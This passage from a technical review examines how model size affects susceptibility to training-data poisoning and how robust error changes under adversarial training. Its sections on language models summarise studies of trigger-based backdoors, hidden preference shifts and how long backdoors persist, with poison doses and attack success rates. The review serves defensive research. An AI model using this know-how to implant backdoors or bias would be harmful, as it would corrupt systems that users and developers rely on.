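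However, they sorted the models into three size groups and, unlike Bowen and colleagues, did not compare models within the same family. Differences between families could hide an effect of size. The table below rearranges their average success rates for one task, writing a poem from a title, for the four families with models of more than one size.

| Family | 2–4 billion | 7–9 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
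|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 38.4% | 35.8% | – | – |
| Llama 3 | 41.6% | 43.8% | – | – |
| Qwen-2 | 30.1% | 37.1% | 52.2% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 33.7% | 46.5% | – | – |

The two Qwen families show a clear rise, Llama 3 hardly changes, and Gemma-2 again falls slightly. So the results on this task look more like those of Bowen and colleagues than the overall correlation suggests. The other two tasks could still differ, since the attack was less successful on both.

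Training method mattered much more than model size. Sun and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When they trained all the weights instead, average attack success fell from 43.1% to 4.7%. Bowen and colleagues also used a form of LoRA, with the same learning rate for every model, so their trend may not carry over to full fine-tuning or to training with settings tuned for each model size.

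Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner comparison in *Phantom Transfer*, because they trained three sizes of Gemma-3 on the same data with the same settings. Each dataset carried a hidden preference for one of 30 public figures. After fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter model favoured more of these figures than the 12-billion and 4-billion models did. This result agrees with Bowen and colleagues, although it covers only one model family and one kind of attack. It also suggests that whatever made Gemma-2 an exception did not carry over to Gemma-3, at least for this attack.

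### A constant number of documents is a shrinking share

In fine-tuning experiments, models of every size usually see the same data. In pretraining, developers give larger models more text, so the poisoned share and the number of poisoned documents can't both stay fixed as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the number stays fixed. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

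They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random starts for each setting, and trained 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, when a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is higher for text that is harder to predict.

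Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, about 22 times smaller. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At that share, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length instead of 250.

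The same 250 poisoned documents had about the same effect at every model size, so larger models were no more vulnerable to a given number of documents. They look far more vulnerable if we measure the poison as a share of the training text, because a share 22 times smaller does the same damage. An attacker who can place a fixed number of documents on the web would find a larger model no harder to poison.

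The gaps between the doses tested could hide moderate differences between model sizes. If the smallest model needed 240 poisoned documents and the largest only 110, both would still fail at 100 and succeed at 250. Results from partway through training reduce this uncertainty somewhat. With 500 poisoned documents spread evenly through the data, a model has seen about 250 of them halfway through training, and Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor took hold at a similar stage at every size.

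They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents remained about equally effective. This is perhaps surprising, because the poisoned documents were much further apart in the longer runs. With 250 documents, a new one arrived about every 48 million tokens for the smallest model and about every billion for the largest. Huang and colleagues' finding that wide networks retain rare patterns for longer would help explain why the largest model still learned the backdoor. But the runs with extra text suggest that the smaller models could also learn it from more widely spaced documents.

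### When the share matters instead

In other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed was different. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that operates software tools. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The threshold depends on the behaviour, the training stage and probably the length of each example, so the figure of 250 documents from the pretraining experiments does not apply generally.

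Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, also report a sharp change at about 250 examples, but the match is probably a coincidence. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 100 to 8,000 number sequences written by another copy of GPT-2, which they had trained to flatter users. At about 250 sequences, the share of flattering answers jumped by more than 50 points, to about 94%. All of the sequences in these runs came from the flattering model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share, and it used only one model size.

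Draganov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Both sets were 40% poisoned, but the larger one had twice as many poisoned examples and should have produced a stronger effect if the number had decided the outcome.

The disagreement may arise because some attacks use a trigger and others don't. Clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Draganov and colleagues' attack in this comparison had no trigger and was meant to change the model's opinions in general, so every clean example could move the model back towards its normal answers. If this explanation is right, the larger training sets used for larger models protect them against attempts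 to shift their general opinions, but not against backdoors. No one appears to have tested this by running both kinds of attack at several model sizes.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides a partial test, since its poison also had no trigger and praised one company or brand over a rival. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues pretrained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and fixed the poisoned share of the tokens at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%. They then measured how often each model preferred the attacker's choice in new comparisons, and subtracted the figure for a clean model of the same size.

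At the highest dose, the shift was about the same at every size, between 18.6 and 20.7 points. At the lowest dose, it rose from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. But the largest model had 20 times as much training text, and therefore 20 times as much poison, so this rise alone doesn't show that larger models are more susceptible. We can remove most of the difference in the amount of poison by comparing a small model with a larger one trained at a tenth of the dose.

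| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million | 65 million | 9.5 points | 709 million | 11.1 points |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million | 18.6 points | 709 million | 17.6 points |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion | 18.7 points |

The larger model shifts more in only one of the four rows. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift better than its share does, even without a trigger, which counts against the explanation above. The results also do not support the idea that larger models learn more from each poisoned token. The comparison is least informative in the bottom two rows, where the shifts seem to be near a ceiling of about 20 points.

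### How much survives later training

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, so a shift in the pretrained model matters most if it survives fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the same clean conversations and safety examples, then measured the preferences again. In the smallest model at the highest dose, poisoned pretraining had raised the preference for the attacker's choice from 55.3% to 73.9%, a shift of 18.6 points. After fine-tuning, the preference was 56.5% in the clean model and 63.9% in the poisoned one, so the shift had fallen to 7.4 points, about 40% of its original size.

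The larger models kept much less.

| Parameters | Shift before, 0.1% poison | Shift after | Share kept | Shift before, 0.001% poison | Shift after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
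| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

At the highest dose, the larger models also end up less biased than the smallest one in absolute terms. At the lowest dose, they shift more but keep a smaller share of the shift, and the remaining bias shows no trend with model size. The test used 20 new comparisons for each of three pairs of companies or brands, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance. The fall in the share kept is more convincing because it also appeared when Graf and colleagues wrote the poisoned data in two other formats.

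It is less clear that size itself caused the fall. Every model used the same learning rate in fine-tuning, and under standard scaling a given learning rate changes a wide network's output more than a narrow one's. Fine-tuning may have removed more of the poison's effect from the larger models because it changed them more. Retuning the learning rate for each size would test this.

According to Bowen and colleagues, an earlier study by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that safety training was less effective at removing backdoors from larger language models than from smaller ones. Based on this and their own results, Bowen and colleagues warned that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

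The two findings can both be true, because they concern different kinds of behaviour. A preference for one company affects ordinary answers, so fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can weaken it. A backdoor stays inactive unless the trigger appears, and the fine-tuning data probably don't contain the trigger. A larger model may also be better at keeping triggered behaviour separate from normal behaviour, so that training the normal behaviour leaves the backdoor intact. Manoj and Blum's memorisation capacity is a formal measure of the room for this kind of separation, though it need not grow with model size.

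Persistence also depends on how the poison was spread through training. Souly and colleagues inserted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text alone. The attack success rate started near 100% in every version and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how densely the poison had been packed. A study comparing persistence across model sizes would therefore need to keep both the amount and the spacing of the poison the same.

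### How clean performance falls with the poison rate

In image networks, Wang and colleagues measured the damage that poison does to performance on clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the amount of poison in language models. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text, and mixed in conversations whose replies were either gibberish or unexpectedly in French. For each poisoned model they trained a clean one with the same design, number of tokens and schedule, and compared the two on clean text. Their measure is the relative increase in perplexity,

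Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens. They found that it approximately followed a power law,

Δ(ε) ≈ Cε^a.

This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope a and a height set by C. Doubling the poison doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. Both C and a changed during training. When Halder and colleagues compared models at the training length that Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws give for each size, both rose with model size.

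A larger model can still suffer less at low poison rates. Since ε is less than 1, a higher exponent makes ε^a smaller, which works against the higher C. Suppose, using invented values, that a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.2. With 10% poison, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 12.6% in the large one. With 1% poison, it rises by 1% in the small model and 0.8% in the large one. The increases are equal at a poison rate of about 3%, below which the large model suffers less even in relative terms.

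The models also differed in how long they were trained relative to their size. The recommended training length grows more slowly than the parameter count, so the 135-million-parameter model had about 64 training tokens per parameter and the 774-million-parameter model had about 21. The largest model's listed budget, 39.9 billion tokens, is twice what the paper's formula gives. Because C and a also drift as training continues, these training differences could explain some of the apparent effect of size.

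### Why a smooth model would give an exponent of 2

A non-integer exponent is hard to explain. Halder and colleagues proved that if the loss varies smoothly with the weights and the clean model's weights are exactly optimal, a small amount of poison should almost always give a = 2.

A model with one weight w shows the reason. Suppose the clean data have a loss of w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and the poisoned data have a loss of (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

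(1 − ε)w²/2 + ε(w − 1)²/2.

The slope of this expression is w − ε, so the poison moves the minimum from w = 0 to w = ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this shift raises it by only ε²/2. With 1% poison the increase is 0.00005, and with 2% it is 0.0002, or four times as much.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let g be the difference between the poisoned and clean gradients at the clean optimum, H the curvature of the clean training loss and G the curvature of the clean test loss. The weights move by approximately −εH⁻¹g, and the clean test loss rises by approximately

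(ε²/2) gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g.

The linear term in ε vanishes because the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum. "Smooth" here means analytic, so near the optimum the loss equals a power series in whole powers of ε, and the leading exponent cannot be a fraction such as 1.5.

Real training runs usually stop before the minimum, so the linear term returns. If the clean model in the example had stopped at w = 0.1 and the poison moved it to 0.1 + ε, the clean loss would rise by 0.1ε + ε²/2. The exponent is near 1 at small poison rates, where the linear term dominates, and approaches 2 at large rates. Halder and colleagues argue that this linear term can't account for the fractional exponents they saw in their stronger models. But over a narrow range of poison rates, the sum of the two terms can closely resemble a fractional power. At ε = 0.2, for instance, the curve in the example has a slope of exactly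 1.5 on logarithmic axes.

Their own explanation is that some directions in the space of weights are almost flat, so training takes a very long time to settle them. After training for a time T, suppose the clean error that remains in these directions has shrunk in proportion to T^(−β), while the influence of the poison has grown in proportion to T^γ. The two balance when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). At that point the damage, which is proportional to ε²T^(2γ), becomes proportional to

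ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

With β = 3 and γ = 1, the exponent is 1.5. If the clean error vanishes very quickly, β is large and the exponent returns to 2. On this account, as training continues, the exponent falls from near 1 in small models and rises from near 1 in large ones, which would fit the larger models' steeper slopes. But the explanation holds only if the training runs stopped near the balance point, which Halder and colleagues state as an assumption. They found evidence of many nearly flat directions in a model with 168 million parameters.

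They also solved a simplified linear model exactly, and found that the ratio of parameters to examples changes the exponent relating damage to the poisoned fraction ε. The inputs are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible, and the learner clips large values at the best possible level. For one tail strength, the damage is proportional to ε if examples vastly outnumber parameters, but to √ε if the ratio stays fixed as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants, 1% poison then does damage of 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

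This happens because each parameter in this model learns from its own examples. With plenty of data, every parameter has many clean examples for each poisoned one, so the poison is diluted. With few examples per parameter, most parameters have no poisoned examples, but a single one can overwhelm the handful of clean ones. This supports the suspicion that a model with too many parameters for its data is more fragile. But adding a parameter to this model also adds an input dimension, as in Chatterji and Long's simulations, so it is not directly equivalent to widening a network.

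### Does the larger model ever end up worse?

The rise in relative damage would contradict the rule that larger models generalise better only if the poisoned large model had a higher perplexity than the poisoned small one. Halder and colleagues' curves can't show whether this happened, because they divide each poisoned model's perplexity by that of the same-sized clean model, removing the difference between sizes. We can still estimate how much damage it would take.

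Kaplan and colleagues' formula for clean loss gives a rough starting point. If we exclude the output layer from the parameter count, it predicts a loss of 2.83 (a perplexity of about 16.9) for the 135-million-parameter model at its training length and 2.44 (about 11.5) for the 774-million-parameter one. The formula was fitted to different web text, so the exact values will differ, but the gap should be roughly this size.

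Suppose poison raises the small model's perplexity by 10%, to 18.6. The large model's perplexity would have to rise by more than 61% to exceed that. A 30% rise, three times the small model's, would bring it to only about 14.9. Halder and colleagues focused mainly on small degradations, for which the relative increase in perplexity almost equals the increase in loss, so the large model is unlikely to end up with higher perplexity than the small one within their main range. This would be easier to produce at much higher poison rates, or between models that are close in size.

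Results from fine-tuning are also some evidence against a reversal. Sun and colleagues tested all 12 of their models on three standard exams before and after poisoning. The average change was 0.6 percentage points for the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and 0.9 for the largest (32 billion), and no exam score changed by more than 3.4 points. Differences in ability between models of such different sizes are usually much larger. But this attack was designed not to affect ordinary performance, so it is a weak test of whether poisoning could make larger models perform worse than smaller ones.

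An attack meant to do general damage would be a better test, and it might work by making training fail altogether. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* found that random tokens in the training text made training diverge in this way more often for larger models. A large model whose training has diverged can easily be worse than a small one that trained normally. However, developers would notice the failure and could restart from an earlier point or remove the data that caused it.

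## Does adversarial training get worse as networks widen?

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs the training images to prepare the network for perturbed test images, whereas in the attacks discussed so far, someone else corrupted the training data. Success is therefore measured by robust error, the error rate on perturbed test images. On photographs, wider networks usually have lower robust error if training stops at the right time and gives more weight to stability as the network widens. In simpler, exactly solvable models, extra parameters can increase robust error.

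### Natural risk and a penalty for instability

Adversarial training chooses the weights w that minimise the average loss ℓ on the training images when each is altered by the worst perturbation δ within a radius ε.

Finding the exact worst case is impractical, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation and takes several small steps that increase the loss. After each step, it trims any pixel change that exceeds the allowed radius. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, so each colour value can change by about 3% of its range. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so the robust error it measures may be too low.

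The worst-case loss is the loss on the clean image plus the increase that the perturbation causes. Developers can give this increase its own weight λ:

average of [ℓ(f_w(x), y) + λ × (max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y) − ℓ(f_w(x), y))].

The clean loss is the natural risk, and the increase in loss when the image is perturbed is the robust penalty, which is multiplied by λ. Suppose an image has a loss of 0.3 when clean and 1.1 when perturbed, so the penalty is 0.8. With λ = 1 the total is 1.1, the same as in the original objective. With λ = 6 it is 5.1, and training gives much more weight to keeping the network's output stable. TRADES, a widely used variant, instead penalises the change in the network's predicted probabilities. A network that gives every image the same output has no penalty, so a very large λ produces a stable but useless classifier.

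### Wider networks are more accurate but less stable

Wu, Chen and colleagues used this split to study width in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*. A network is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and no permitted perturbation changes its answer. They used the term "perturbation stability" for the share of images on which no permitted perturbation changes the answer, whether or not that answer is right.

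They trained WideResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. The widen factor multiplies the number of filters in its layers. The table gives their results at λ = 6, the value recommended in the TRADES paper, and at the λ that gave each width its highest robust accuracy.

| Widen factor | λ | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
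| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, as width increases, natural accuracy rises and stability falls. Robust accuracy rises by more than 6 points between widen factors 1 and 5, then falls slightly at 10.

The fall in stability is less alarming than it sounds, since the narrow network is more stable only because it makes more mistakes that no perturbation can change. The share of images on which a network is stable but wrong, which is stability minus robust accuracy, is 21.5% at widen factor 1 and 13.1% at widen factor 10. The wide network has much higher robust accuracy.

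The drop between widen factors 5 and 10 is also weak evidence that width does harm. It is 0.27 points, smaller than the 0.39-point variation that Wu and colleagues report across three runs at widen factor 10. At λ = 6, the wider network did better against all three of the other attacks they tested, by 0.5 to 0.9 points. With ordinary adversarial training (λ = 1), the drop under PGD was larger, from 50.87% to 50.12%.

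### Why sensitivity might grow with width

To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues looked at the local Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the loss anywhere within ε of an image. A perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by at most εL, so a network with a small L has a small robust penalty. They proved that in a lazy network with H layers of width m, L is at most of order √(mH). Making the network 100 times as wide therefore raises this limit on L tenfold.

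This is a worst-case bound, like Wang and colleagues' limits, so it does not prove that the slope grows with width. The proof also requires ε to be smaller than a constant divided by H⁶(log m)³. For 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the theorem covers only very small perturbations.

Their measurements are better evidence. While training WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, they recorded the largest slope among the ten steps of each attack, which was generally larger in wider networks. Sensitivity therefore grew with width in practical networks trained with the same recipe, but it may not grow under every recipe.

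### Raising the penalty with width

If wide networks are too sensitive at a given λ, a larger λ should help them. In the table above, the best λ rises from 9 to 12 to 18 as the network widens. At these values, all three networks are stable on about 72% of images, and the wider ones do better because they are more accurate. The best result for widen factor 10 is 0.8 points above the best for widen factor 5, whereas the wider network did slightly worse before λ was retuned.

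Ordinary adversarial training showed the same pattern. The best robust accuracy was 49.24% at widen factor 1, 54.36% at 5 and 55.78% at 10. The widest network did best at λ = 2, the largest value tried, so a larger λ might have improved it further. On CIFAR-100, increasing λ from 6 to 18 raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.48% to 32.98%, whereas the network with widen factor 5 peaked at 31.57%.

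Searching for λ on a wide network is expensive, because each training run has to attack every image repeatedly. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed width-adjusted regularisation. The developer tunes λ on a narrow network and records ζ, the ratio of natural risk to robust penalty at the end of training. While training a wide network, the method repeatedly updates λ to

λ + 0.1 × (ζ − natural risk ÷ robust penalty),

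and never lets it fall below zero. If the wide network is too sensitive, its penalty is large and the ratio is below ζ, so λ rises until the balance returns.

For widen factor 10, the method gave λ = 16.43 and a robust accuracy of 56.46%, compared with 56.43% for the manual search. It took 50 GPU hours, including tuning the narrow network, while the manual search took 192. The adjusted penalty also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks, from 53.08% with standard TRADES to 54.73% for a network of the same size.

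### Training for too long

The length of training can matter more than width. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks adversarially until their error on the perturbed training images levelled off. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, training a published network further raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%.

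Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, because clean test error was slightly lower at the end of training (13.4%) than when the network was most robust (13.9%). Wu and colleagues likewise attributed it mainly to falling stability.

Rice and colleagues then varied the widen factor of a 28-layer WideResNet, keeping the training settings the same. The final robust error followed a double descent curve that peaked near a widen factor of 5. Beyond the peak, the error kept falling as the network widened, up to the widest network their hardware could train.

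| Widen factor | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width lowered robust error by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.6 points at the end of training. Stopping at the best checkpoint instead of training to the end lowered it by 7 to 8 points. The wider network still overfitted, and when trained to the end it was much less robust than the narrower network stopped at its best checkpoint.

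The lowest errors are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best point in training. The effect is small: with a smaller network, the error was 46.9% when they used 1,000 separate validation images and 46.7% when they used the test images. They also tried weight decay and several ways of altering the training images, but none of these alone did better than early stopping.

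Width also did no obvious damage in a smaller experiment. *Concave Certificates* (2026) reports that widening or deepening a network adversarially trained on 1,000 MNIST images did not sharply increase its generalisation gap. However, the gap is a poor substitute for robust error.

### Exact curves for random features

The clearest case against size comes from a model that theorists can solve. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed a random features model with N features and n training examples. Each input x consists of d independent standard normal numbers, and its label is

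y = β·x + noise,

where the vector β has length 1. Training minimises the squared error under the worst perturbation of length up to ε, and the test allows perturbations of the same size. As N, n and d grow in proportion, the robust error converges to a value that they can compute by solving a small optimisation problem. Simulations with d = 100, n = 300 and a noise variance of 0.5 closely matched the theory.

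When the adversary is very weak, error follows the double descent curve that Mei and Montanari calculated and is lowest when N/n is infinite. A stronger adversary can move this minimum. With three examples per input dimension and no label noise, robust error was lowest at a finite N/n above 1 for every ε up to 0.5, and rose as the model grew further. With a noise variance of 0.5, the same happened for ε up to 0.05. With ε = 0.1 and at least ten examples per dimension, the minimum in one of the noise settings was at an N/n below 1, where the model is underparameterised.

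An underparameterised model can still be large relative to the input dimension, d. With 100 input dimensions and 1,000 examples, a model with 900 features is underparameterised, even though it has nine features per dimension. Because the target is linear, the number of features needed to represent it well is proportional to d and does not increase with more examples.

For a strong adversary, with ε of 1 or more, the curve rises to a peak and then falls, but never below its starting point. At every size, the trained model does worse than one that always predicts zero. This must be a failure to generalise, because the model could have predicted zero by setting all its weights to zero, but training found weights that fitted the training examples better.

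These perturbations are large in the direction that matters. An input with 100 dimensions has a length of about 10, so ε = 1 moves it by only a tenth of its length. But β·x has a standard deviation of 1, so a perturbation along β can shift the true target by a full standard deviation. We can check how much this leaves to learn by considering a predictor that knows β exactly and answers aβ·x for some constant a. With τ² for the noise variance, its robust error is

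(1 − a)² + τ² + ε²a² + 2εa√(2/π)√((1 − a)² + τ²).

Always predicting zero (a = 0) gives an error of 1.5 when τ² = 0.5. At ε = 1, the best choice of a lowers this only to about 1.499. Even perfect knowledge of the signal barely helps such a predictor, so it is unsurprising that a model trained on 300 examples does worse than always predicting zero. At ε = 0.1, the best choice of a lowers the error to about 0.62, so learning the signal can help much more. The curves for weak adversaries are therefore better evidence that size itself can do harm.

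The model has no adjustable penalty, and training always uses the same ε as the test. The curves therefore don't show whether a larger penalty would restore the advantage of size, as it did for WideResNets.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

An attack can shift the true target, or it can fool the model while the right answer stays the same. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call an attack consistent if the perturbation leaves the true score unchanged. For a linear rule with weights w\*, this means the perturbation is perpendicular to w\*. No consistent attack of any size can fool a model whose weights point exactly along w\*.

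If the labels have no noise, the consistent robust error at radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller radius ρε. For attacks limited by Euclidean distance, ρ is the length of the weight vector's component perpendicular to w\*, divided by the length of the whole vector. If ρ is 0.3, an attacker limited to consistent perturbations needs more than three times the radius to cause the same error as an attacker without that limit.

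Vilucchio and colleagues found that more parameters can improve overall resistance to consistent attacks while making some inputs more vulnerable, and that these trends can reverse when the number of parameters becomes extreme. Hassani and Javanmard allow inconsistent perturbations, which can change the correct output, so part of the robust error in their curves comes from that change rather than from a mistake by the model.

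### Is fitting every example the real cause?

Large networks often fit their training data exactly, and exact fitting may explain much of the harm. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression with d inputs, n examples and perfect labels, and tested the trained models with consistent perturbations. When d exceeds n, gradient descent without a penalty finds the shortest weight vector that fits every example.

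Let P be the squared error in the model's weights along the true direction and Q the squared length of its weights at right angles to it. The robust error is

P + (1 + ε²)Q + √((8ε²/π) × Q(P + Q)).

A consistent attacker can exploit only Q. A ridge penalty shrinks all the weights, which lowers Q but raises P. The table gives the formulas' results for d/n = 2 and ε = 0.4.

| Ridge penalty | P | Q | Standard error | Robust error |
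|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fits every example) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |

Standard error is lowest when the model fits every example, but robust error is lowest with a moderate penalty. The best penalty grows with d/n, the number of parameters per example, just as the wider WideResNets needed more regularisation. At d/n = 8, the model that fits every example has a robust error of about 1.09, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. As in other linear models, adding parameters also adds input dimensions, so the result does not isolate the effect of width.

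Donhauser and colleagues found the same effect in adversarially trained linear classifiers. Once the model fitted every perturbed training example, weakening the penalty further substantially increased its error on both clean and perturbed test inputs. Flipping some of the training labels could even make an unpenalised classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit every example, though a well-chosen penalty worked better.

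Noisy labels can reduce robustness more directly. If a model reproduces every training label, including its random error, an attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training point, where the model's prediction is off by that point's error. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved that this harms every method that fits noisy data closely enough, whatever its architecture. For n examples in d dimensions and a small attack radius r, the extra robust error is of order nr^d, which is roughly the expected number of training points within distance r of the test input.

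More data can therefore make such a model less robust. With d = 2 and r = 0.01, nr^d is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 10 for 100,000. Once nr^d is well above 1, the robust error stops shrinking and eventually grows without limit. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. In a one-dimensional simulation with 80 examples, raising r from 0 (no attack) to 0.05 increased the error of a smooth estimator from 0.072 to 0.158, and that of an estimator that fitted every point from 0.093 to 0.827.

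This mechanism probably matters less for images. With 784 pixels and r = 0.1, r^d is 10^−784, so no realistic number of training images would put one within reach by chance. But the theorem assumes that inputs are spread throughout the whole space, and real images are not.

If exact fitting is the cause, a very wide network should be safe if training stops before it fits every example. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) proved this in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* for an idealised lazy network of unlimited width, trained on clean inputs with noisy labels. With early stopping, the network's robust error shrinks at the best rate any method can achieve. If training continues until the network fits every example, its robust error diverges. The width is the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from how long training lasts.

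Exact fitting does not always do harm. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can fit every perturbed training image and still have a small robust test error, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbations are small enough. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that networks with both properties exist for well-separated classes, but not that ordinary training would find them.

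### Robust learning needs more data

Some robust error occurs at any width because the training set is too small for any method to avoid it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two classes of points in d dimensions, scattered around the centres θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). One labelled example is enough to classify 99% of clean points correctly.

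A simple classifier averages n labelled examples to estimate θ and uses the estimate as its weights. A clean point then scores about d on the correct side. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When noise dominates the estimate, this drop is about 0.8εσd/√n. To keep it below d, n must be at least about 0.64ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs at least about this many examples, up to a logarithmic factor. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values per image, √d is about 55.

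The result applies to this artificial data, but the same gap between training and test accuracy appeared on photographs. A WideResNet correctly classified all of its perturbed CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of perturbed test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, accuracy on perturbed test images was about 90%, close to the accuracy on perturbed training images.

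Extra data also helped in the width experiments. Rice and colleagues added photographs that another network had labelled, and the lowest robust error of a ResNet-18 fell from 46.7% to 40.2%. When Wu and colleagues combined extra unlabelled images with their adjusted penalty, increasing the widen factor of a 28-layer network from 10 to 20 raised its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.02% to 61.84%.

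## Does robustness require a large network?

Extra parameters raised robust error in several solvable models, but a network can also be too small for adversarial training to work. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than it needs just to fit the data. A large size is therefore necessary for this kind of robustness, but the theorem does not imply that a larger network will be more robust.

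### When the network is too small

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST against PGD attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had 2 filters in one layer, 4 in the next and 64 hidden units. They made wider networks by repeatedly doubling these numbers, keeping the number of layers fixed.

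The narrowest networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Bubeck and Sellke read off a plot in the paper that robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The WideResNet experiments on CIFAR-10 showed no gain nearly as large, probably because even their narrowest networks were big enough to learn the task.

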